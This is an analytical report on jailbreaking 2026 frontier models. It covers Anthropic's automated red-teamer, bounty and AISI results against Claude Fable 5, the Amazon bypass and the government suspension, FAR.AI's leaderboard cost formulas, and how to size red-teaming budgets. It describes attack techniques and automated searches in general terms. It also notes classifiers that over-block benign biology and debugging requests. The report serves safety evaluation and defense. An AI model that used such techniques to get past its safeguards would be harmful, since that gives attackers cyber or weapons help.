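Anthropic compared Anvil with a bounty on its biology classifier, in which people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. The participants found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than people did in 23 of 24 test combinations and matched them in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reports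 that Anvil took under 48 hours.

Anvil also broke through cybersecurity safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking 30 minutes to 3.5 hours each time. In a test of whether a model would leak its private reasoning, it found the first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200, according to 智东西.

Anthropic built both the attacker and the defense, and outsiders may not have an attacker this good. Still, the comparison shows that a long human test can overstate a defense's strength, because the bounty's results alone would have made the biology classifier seem much stronger than it was.

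Anthropic has also added a safeguard that doesn't depend on blocking every attack. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, in use since June 2026, that asks Claude after each response whether the conversation looks harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It has also detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

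These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't show how much misuse both systems miss. A jailbreak that fools Claude might also distort its judgment of the conversation. But an attacker who has to send hundreds of thousands of queries gives a system like this many chances to detect the attack, so it can be useful even if it flags only some of the queries.

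## What happened after Claude Fable 5 passed 1,000 hours of jailbreak testing?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the company cut off every user because the US government had learned of a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Outside testers had spent about 1,000 hours attacking those safeguards, or very similar ones, without finding a universal jailbreak, and the bypass that worried the government wasn't universal.

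### What testers tried before the release

Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations, as with the later 5.1 versions. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow the two-stage design of the latest Constitutional Classifiers. At launch, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered requests that the safeguards flagged.

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". But that figure comes mainly from attacks on a different model. As Anthropic explains in the system card, participants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier and a similar probe. Only a smaller private bounty used Fable 5 itself. These were the main tests of the cybersecurity safeguards:

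| Testers | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | no universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | no jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | a few hours, then about two days | answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
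| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | five days to adapt an earlier attack | an exploit for a Firefox flaw |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | no harmful answers |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

Anthropic's automated attacker had completed 57% of the same tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards, so the new safeguards were clearly stronger. Trajectory Labs also spent about five days on AISI's automated attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, and got some individual answers but no universal jailbreak.

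Anthropic lists several weaknesses in the bounties. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. The test was also short for such a rare flaw. Testers in the February 2025 demo found about one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. At that rate, there would have been a 76% chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, though the demo and the bounties had different tasks and rules.

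AISI made faster progress, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row, but they couldn't reliably get it to finish a long task. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model. AISI also warned against using these times to measure robustness, because it had needed to adapt its methods to long tasks.

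Anthropic had expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and had said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

### From Amazon's report to the return on July 1

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, used a series of prompts to get Fable 5 to provide cyberattack information that its safeguards should have blocked. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials, according to Fortune (2026). It isn't clear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback on the model.

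Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the next day, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). A formal letter that afternoon barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

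Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On June 26, the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

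### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line", according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Techzine reported that more than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order.

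Anthropic mainly argued that attackers had gained nothing new. In its tests, weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, but every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

Fortune reported that officials maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. But the letter to Anthropic contained no details of the security concern, so the government's case is hard to assess.

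Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the particular answers in Amazon's report weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique isn't. Without safeguards, the model behind Fable 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. If a request to fix code could also get Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities that other models miss, the bypass would be serious. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but its published comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in the report.

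A jailbreak that works on easy tasks can still be a warning. Anthropic designed red-teaming tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the safeguards were probably responsible rather than a lack of ability. A universal jailbreak on those tasks would have alarmed Anthropic even though weaker models could do the same work, because an attacker could have used it for harder tasks too. The main open question is whether Amazon's technique would also have worked on harder tasks.

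Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only what it calls the safety margin, requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block as a precaution. Suppose the cinema's chatbot refuses to discuss plots at all, to avoid ever revealing an ending. A customer who gets it to describe the opening scene has bypassed the safeguard but still doesn't know how the film ends.

That explanation fits most of Amazon's findings better than it fits the exploit code. Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that the classifiers should block. The code in Amazon's report was a mild example, since much weaker models could write it, but the safeguards were supposed to stop this kind of output.

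Anthropic warned that if the government treated every narrow jailbreak this way, no leading developer could release a new model. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar cybersecurity concerns, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

### Did the tests fail?

Amazon's finding was consistent with the system card. Amazon did not find a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic still knew of none when Fable 5 returned. Testers had found narrow jailbreaks before the release, and at least one of them, the Firefox exploit, looks more serious than anything Anthropic described from Amazon's report.

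But the bounties couldn't measure how often Fable 5 would give smaller amounts of restricted help. They rewarded participants for getting the model to complete offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system. Someone who got it to find ordinary bugs would have earned little. Another 1,000 hours of testing under the same rules would have improved the evidence on universal jailbreaks but revealed little about requests like Amazon's.

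The meaning of "universal" also made the result look broader than it was. In its launch post, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets people use the model as if it had no safeguards, and said that outside red teams had found none "on long-form agentic tasks". In Anthropic's 2025 tests, testers only had to get answers to a set of questions. AISI's early jailbreak of Fable 5 got answers to questions in more than one area, so it might have counted as universal under the older approach, depending on how many questions it worked for.

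Anthropic had tested for a narrower problem than the one that prompted the government to act. The system card makes this reasonably clear, but a reader who saw only the 1,000-hour figure could easily have thought the testing covered more.

### Four criteria for severity

Anthropic responded to the dispute by proposing a common way to rate jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria. The last column gives a rough idea of how Amazon's bypass might score, based on the public accounts:

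| Criterion | What earns a high score | Amazon's bypass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | The attacker gets help that existing tools and weaker models can't provide | None according to Anthropic, but officials disagreed |
| Breadth | The same technique works for many offensive tasks | Low or moderate, with several vulnerabilities but mostly one kind of task |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little skill or effort | Fairly high, since the prompts were simple |
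| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | High once the press had described it |

Assessors add the scores and convert the total to a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. They may raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at level 0, however easy or well known the technique is. Under these rules, accepting Anthropic's view of the capability gain would settle the dispute in its favor.

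That rule makes sense because a jailbreak does little harm if it provides only what anyone can get elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before it was public would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

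The drawback is that the baseline includes other companies' models. If every developer's safeguards let through the same dangerous help, a jailbreak that provides it will score zero for all of them, even though the danger remains. Anthropic also drafted these criteria while defending itself against the government, and its defense relied on the criterion that can end an assessment. Anthropic calls the scheme an early draft and has asked for criticism.

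### The cost of the fix

The figure of over 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, a static attack. It doesn't measure how well the new classifier would do against someone who reworded the request until it worked. Even the unchanged technique might get through if an attacker repeated it often enough. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

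However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. The original safeguards were already stricter than those on any previous Claude model, although Anthropic's early data had shown that more than 95% of sessions never switched to Opus 4.8. Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities among the benign uses that the classifiers aren't meant to block, so the change made the safeguards worse at allowing benign work.

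The new classifier's benefit is harder to see. When Fable 5 returned, its blocked requests still went to Opus 4.8, which could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so the classifier hardly hindered an attacker looking for them. It is useful only if it blocks similar requests where Fable 5 would have given help that Opus 4.8 couldn't. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong.

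### Looser biology filters and a pause on new releases

Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A lack of reports would be weak evidence of robustness, because Anvil did far better than people in the biology bounty.

Anthropic loosened the biology filters while tightening the cybersecurity ones. At launch, Fable 5's filters had blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. On August 7, Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). The classifier still blocked research that could serve either medicine or weapons, such as virology, toxicology and molecular design.

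Anthropic checked that the new classifier generally still caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement gives no results from attempts to jailbreak it. Those results would matter because the new classifier has a smaller safety margin. An attacker who slightly misleads a very broad filter may get only a harmless answer, but the same trick may get a dangerous answer past a narrower one. The new classifier may also be better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which would offset some of that risk. Anthropic later released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

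On November 30, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage gives no test results, and it doesn't imply that the safeguards on existing models had failed, since the standard rises with a model's abilities.

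The pause is separate from the decision, in the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

When Anthropic paused the release in November, it reversed the choice it had made with Fable 5. In August, it explained that it had released Fable 5 with very broad biology filters because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

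## Is a defense that falls only to a large budget a failure?

AISI's automated attack beat Anthropic's classifiers for $330 in queries, but only after months of development, and people had already spent thousands of hours on earlier versions. Researchers disagree about what a safeguard is for, so some would take this as proof that the classifiers are broken and others as proof that they work fairly well.

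### The case for calling it broken

Computer security has a rule that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed it for military ciphers in 1883. The rule makes sense because designs leak, and defenders are bad at guessing who will attack them and how skilled those people will be. By this standard, a defense that an attacker can defeat with a day of ordinary computing is broken, even if no criminal has done so yet.

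Cryptographers accept that trying every key would eventually break most ciphers. But each extra bit in the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, so cryptographers can make keys too long for any realistic amount of computing to find. Nobody knows how to get that kind of margin for a language model. Testers can measure only the effort needed for the most efficient attack they know, and that effort drops as soon as someone thinks of a better one.

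A universal jailbreak is also easy to copy. If one expert finds it, thousands of beginners can use it, so a safeguard meant to stop beginners may have to stop experts too. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

### The case for raising the price

Safe makers advertise how many minutes a safe resists a burglar with tools. The safe works if the alarm brings someone before the burglar gets in. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar aim for AI safeguards. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and it tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

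The effort a jailbreak takes matters most in long projects. OpenAI expects a serious cyberattack to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the effort would add up and the quality of the work would suffer. For biology, OpenAI hopes that frequent refusals and bans will wear down someone who needs repeated help with a weapon.

Adam Gleave, who runs the nonprofit FAR.AI, spent much of a decade arguing that attackers would always have the advantage. According to the podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* from The Cognitive Revolution, he has changed his mind about attacks that seek detailed, multi-turn help with harmful requests. An attacker can fool an image classifier with invisible noise, but this kind of attack succeeds only if the language model understands the harmful request and keeps helping for thousands of words without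 any monitor detecting it.

The strict standard also can't rank today's safeguards for a developer choosing between them. AISI has jailbroken every model it has tested, so all of them fail the standard, whether their safeguards last ten minutes or seven hours.

### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tries to estimate how much it costs to break a model's safeguards. The team ran the same attacks on four leading models in June and July. They collected 67 techniques, most of them public, such as role-play, false claims of authority and text encodings. These rarely work alone but can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced red teamer put together from techniques that tend to work.

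Each combination went through up to three rounds in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To pass them, it had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. A combination that passed the last round in any domain counted as a universal jailbreak.

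| Model | Requests answered without a jailbreak, ten tries each | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | none found |

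Without a jailbreak, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol looked equally safe. But 46% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Gemini, and none were for GPT-5.6 Sol. The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any particular model.

The 75% threshold is stricter than it sounds. An answer counted as a success only if three automated evaluators all judged it harmful, relevant and detailed enough. Compared with human labels, they wrongly passed 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the evaluators missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67% on average. They may miss fewer answers from the strongest jailbreaks, since ten combinations reached the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal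 biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

Fable 5's result mostly reflects its filters, which blocked all the plain requests before the model could answer. Anthropic loosened the biology filters in August, after the test.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

For the two models that held, FAR.AI estimates that finding a universal jailbreak would cost more than about $14,200. The estimate assumes an attacker who takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than half succeed. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests and stops at the first that reaches 75%.

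The number 103 comes from a standard formula for sample sizes. The attacker wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a jailbreak whose true success rate is only 75%, and at least an 80% chance of accepting one that works 85% of the time. That requires

$$\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75\times0.25}+0.842\sqrt{0.85\times0.15}}{0.10}\right)^2\approx 103.$$

The expected cost of finding one universal jailbreak is then

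$$\bar c\;\bigl[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\bigr]\;\times\;\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\;\times\;R.$$

Here c̄ is the average price of an attempt, and s̄ is the average chance that a combination survives the first eight requests. V is the number of combinations tested, and w_v is the chance that combination v passes both stages. R is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and greater than 1 if they are variations on one idea, because near-copies are harder to find by chance than the same number of separate weaknesses.

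When no combination works, the sum of the w_v is close to zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues therefore replace the sum with −ln(0.05), or about 3, which is the rule of three again. With 1,000 random combinations, the attacker would need to try about 334 on average. At 103 requests each, that is about 34,400 requests, so a total of $14,200 works out to roughly 41 cents per request.

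But an attacker who drops bad combinations early wouldn't make 103 attempts on each. If nearly all combinations failed the first stage, the attacker would make about eight attempts on each, for a total of around $1,100 at the same price. The appendix gives $14,200 for attackers with and without the first stage, and for all four models despite their different prices, so the formula can't have produced that figure directly in every case.

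This matters because the prices for the weaker models do assume an attacker who drops bad combinations early. Under the same formula, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain and excluding biology. FAR.AI advertises a gap of more than a hundredfold between the strongest and weakest models. If the strongest model's price were $1,100, the gap would be about two to eleven times. Since $1,100 would also be a lower bound, the real gap could be much larger, but the test doesn't establish its size.

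The headline prices of $58 and $278 come from a simpler method, which divides what the team spent by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. With this method, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for cyber, Grok's cheapest domain. The appendix's formula gives $206, which makes cyber the most expensive of the four domains where Grok broke. The formula discounts near-copies and jailbreaks that barely pass the threshold, so many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been one or the other.

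The lower bound also depends on the size of the test. If FAR.AI had tried 2,000 random combinations without success, the bound would have doubled for the same models. It is also a bound on the average cost, so some attackers would pay less. If 0.3% of combinations worked, about the highest share consistent with the results, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

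The bound's biggest limitation is that it covers only this method. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking because running a separate search for every model and request would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found this pattern on Fable 5.

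AISI's tests of GPT-5.6 show how much the exclusion matters. According to OpenAI, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. Outsiders would probably need longer, because AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policies, and could see immediately whether the classifiers had flagged something. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but AISI expected to find similar ones.

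So the leaderboard supports the cost view only for attackers who combine known techniques without adapting them. Many attackers may work this way, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would stop far more of them than Grok or Gemini. But the leaderboard provides no evidence that Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would stop a capable attacker who knows its design.

### How long AISI needs

AISI has published the time it took to jailbreak several models:

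| Model | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier of two unnamed models | about 10 minutes, with a known public attack |
| Later one, released six months afterwards | more than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, reported in May 2026 | 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | a few hours for single questions, with no reliable jailbreak for long tasks after about two more days |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | often within hours, in every round |

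The first two figures come from Xander Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*. They show a roughly fortyfold increase, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also highlighted in December 2025. According to The Decoder, the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

The 2026 figures don't show another increase like that. But they all concern cyberattacks, and AISI had unusual access to GPT-5.6's safeguards. The attackers have also improved. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress, and the hours in the table don't include the time spent building those skills. If better attackers need the same number of hours, the defenses have probably improved too.

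Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break models from OpenAI or Anthropic, but FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

OpenAI's newer models may be harder still to jailbreak. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms looked for jailbreaks that bypassed the safeguards without making the model much less capable, and found none. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and then added protections against them. OpenAI says Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these results includes a time that we can compare with AISI's.

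### Rising costs for some developers

Attacks have become harder mainly where developers have worked on defenses. Davies finds that more capable models are only slightly harder to jailbreak, and he attributes the big improvements to targeted investment. His team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours.

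The expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Gleave says that developers started with biology partly because harmless and dangerous requests are easier to tell apart there, and that a new safeguard takes about a year to get ready.

An attacker who can't break one model can switch to another. For any task that Grok can handle, a strong safeguard on Fable 5 protects very little, because the attacker only has to pay what the task costs on Grok. The safeguard is still valuable for tasks that only the strongest models can do. The argument that a defense is useful if it makes attacks expensive is therefore stronger for the most capable models than for the rest.

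### What automation changes

Hours of human effort become a poor measure of robustness once software carries out the attack. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, only had to be invented once. Gleave expects the most effective attacks to rely mainly on human persuasion techniques and to use automated search to make them reliable.

Defenders can also automate the search for attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a benchmark of tasks involving software vulnerabilities. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model initially completed 10% of the tasks, but it completed none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.0% with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would have lost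 almost no capability.

OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. In tests with that attacker, the success rate of prompt injections fell from 3.77% on GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% on Astra. An attacker who learned nothing between attempts would therefore need about 18 times as many attempts per success, on average. But OpenAI trained against this kind of attacker, so a different kind might succeed more often.

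OpenAI can search for jailbreaks before release and inspect its own safeguards, which outsiders can't. But attackers need only one success, and AISI kept finding jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's enormous search. The published results don't show whether automation helps attackers or defenders more.

### Making attackers keep paying

A high price deters attackers most if they have to pay it repeatedly. Suppose a universal jailbreak costs $14,200 to find. If the developer discovers and blocks each one within a week, an attacker who wants constant access has to spend about $14,200 a week. If a jailbreak stays secret and works for a year, the cost is about $273 a week, and a group of attackers can split that cost.

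Bans can also raise the price of an attack, but they are currently weak. Anthropic blocks customers in China, yet Gleave says that everyone he knows there has a Claude account, and resellers make it cheap to replace a banned one. He suggests a minimum deposit, which wouldn't require users to prove their identity. This could make attacks that use many queries much more expensive. If Boundary Point Jailbreaking used up 3,300 accounts, as in the earlier example, and each forfeited a $100 deposit, the attack would cost $330,000 more.

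Developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, which would also publish how long fixes take for each model. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether an expensive jailbreak will keep working for a week or a year.

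A defense that falls to a large budget has failed if its developer claimed it would stop a capable attacker. If the developer claimed only that it would make attacks take more effort, the defense can still be a success, but the developer should be able to show that they detect attacks and quickly fix the flaws those attacks exploit. This is much harder to show than a low attack success rate, and few developers have published enough evidence to do so.

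### Which attacks get published

The published record probably makes defenses look weaker than they are in one respect. Researchers can easily publish a successful attack on a well-known defense, but a failed attempt is harder to publish and may only mean that the researchers weren't good enough. Suppose teams attack 20 defenses and break eight. If they publish all eight successes and one of the twelve failures, readers will see that 89% of the defenses fell (eight of nine), when the true share was 40%.

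Researchers also choose which defenses to attack and may prefer ones that look breakable, so the failures in earlier sections are poor evidence of how often defenses fail in general. They are better evidence that low attack success rates in the original papers can be misleading, because clear examples are enough to show that.

For commercial models, the pressure is to underreport successful attacks. Bug bounties for chemical and biological jailbreaks usually require participants to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can keep successful attacks secret even after a fix. Developers also judge how serious each report is, often by unpublished rules, and they have a reason to play down successes because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. A developer's announcement that testers found nothing is therefore selective too.

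FAR.AI's leaderboard has an advantage here. It reports the results for every model tested, including those that its attacks didn't break.

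## How large should the attack budget be in testing before release?

How much testing a developer should do before deciding whether to release a model depends first on what the developer wants to claim afterwards.

### From a claim to a number of attempts

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3/r attempts without a success to rule out a success rate of r per attempt with 95% confidence. To claim that fewer than one attempt in 50,000 succeeds, the developer therefore needs about 150,000 failed attempts. A plan that allows for one success needs about 237,000 attempts, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74.

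An imperfect judge raises these numbers. If the judge recognizes only a share TPR of the real successes, testers need

$$n\approx\frac{3}{r\times\text{TPR}}.$$

With the 23.6% miss rate that Timm and colleagues found in FAR.AI's automated evaluators, 150,000 attempts becomes about 196,000.

Choosing r, the success rate per attempt that testing should rule out, is harder. Suppose attackers will make N attempts in total, and the developer wants at most a 10% chance that any of them works. Then r can be at most about 0.105/N, and testers need 3N/0.105 attempts without a success, or about 28 times as many as the attackers will make. AISI's automated attack on Claude used 660,000 queries. To meet this standard against that many attempts, testers would need almost 19 million attempts without a success.

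A developer can't expect to run more attacks in testing than determined attackers will try after release. But the developer can reduce the number of attempts attackers can make by detecting attacks and banning accounts, which also reduces the testing needed to support the same claim about robustness.

### Why 3/r is only a guide

The formula assumes attempts are independent, but a person working on a jailbreak sends long runs of related queries. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's final classifier system, people made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. If we treat every attempt as independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about one in 42,000.

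We could instead treat each 30-hour project as one try, which gives 58 tries with one success and an upper bound of about 8% on the chance of success per project. At that rate, a dozen people who each spent 30 hours would have a 63% chance of finding at least one serious vulnerability. The count of 58 is rough because many testers probably spent much less than 30 hours, but it seems closer to how people find jailbreaks than a count of 198,000 separate tries.

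The bound also covers only the kind of attack that the testers used. CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with the standard prompt injections from AgentDojo, and the strongest succeeded 11% of the time. Its staff and AISI's red teamers then developed new attacks against that model using some of the benchmark's tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated workplaces they weren't designed for.

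Testers could have run the old attack ten thousand times and measured its success rate to within about 0.6 percentage points, but the rate would still have been 11%.

### Four stopping rules and a late breakthrough

Suppose the cinema tests its chatbot before opening it to customers. An automated search sends 10,000 queries a day for $200, and two human testers together cost $800 a day. They are looking for one strategy that reveals the endings of most films. In the first three days, they find ways to get five individual endings, and then nothing new works for two weeks. On day 18, one of the testers asks for a quiz about a film, with answers, and the chatbot gives away the ending. The same request works for nearly every film.

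The cinema could have chosen any of these stopping rules before the test:

| Stop after | Last day of testing | Queries sent | Money spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new success in 50,000 queries | 8 | 80,000 | $8,000 |
| $12,000 | 12 | 120,000 | $12,000 |
| Two weeks | 14 | 140,000 | $14,000 |
| 150,000 queries | 15 | 150,000 | $15,000 |

Under every rule, the cinema would have reported finding no universal jailbreak. The example is invented, but some of the system-prompt defenses described earlier also withstood hundreds or thousands of attacks before they failed.

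A fixed number of queries is the easiest rule to interpret statistically, but it counts the quiz idea and a random misspelling as one query each. At the price AISI paid per query, 150,000 queries cost about $75, so a tester could cheaply meet the target with minor variations on one bad attack.

Although a fixed number of days fits a release schedule, the length of a test means little without the number of testers and the hours they worked, because two weeks of testing could involve two people or two hundred.

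Stopping at a set cost seems to suit a developer who wants to claim that attacks are expensive, but the claim it supports is smaller than the amount spent. If successes arrive at random and cost C on average, the chance of finding none for $12,000 is

$$e^{-12{,}000/C}.$$

If a break cost less than about $4,000 on average, the chance of spending $12,000 without a success would be below 5%. Spending that much without a success therefore supports the claim that the average cost is higher than $4,000, with this method and at today's prices.

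Waiting for the success curve to flatten is probably the riskiest of the four ways to set the budget, because a flat curve may only mean that one kind of attack has reached its limit. The search used by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving long before its budget ran out, even though human attackers broke scenarios that it never broke.

A flat curve is more useful as a signal to change the attack than to stop testing. The cinema could set a minimum of 150,000 queries, bring in a new method or new people whenever progress stops, and finish only after several such changes have produced no progress. Under that rule, it would have hired a third tester on day 8 instead of opening the chatbot. The new tester might still have missed the quiz, but would have started with different ideas.

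### Dividing the budget between software and people

People made about 114 attempts an hour in the test of Anthropic's final system and about 100 an hour in the public bounty before the release of Claude Fable 5. At 100 an hour, 150,000 attempts take people 1,500 hours, or nearly four weeks for ten full-time testers. Software can send the same number for very little money, so people are worth paying for only if their attempts are much better.

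In FAR.AI's test, combinations of attack techniques chosen by an expert were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more than ten times as often as random combinations were. The expert concentrated on a few techniques that tend to work, while the random combinations included many techniques that made no difference or made an attack worse.

But the expert found no new kinds of weakness. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of these two models and five domains by attack success rate, and the ranking was nearly the same for the expert as for random search (rank correlation 0.93). For models like these, a developer can run a low-effort random search first to find the weakest areas, then have people work on those.

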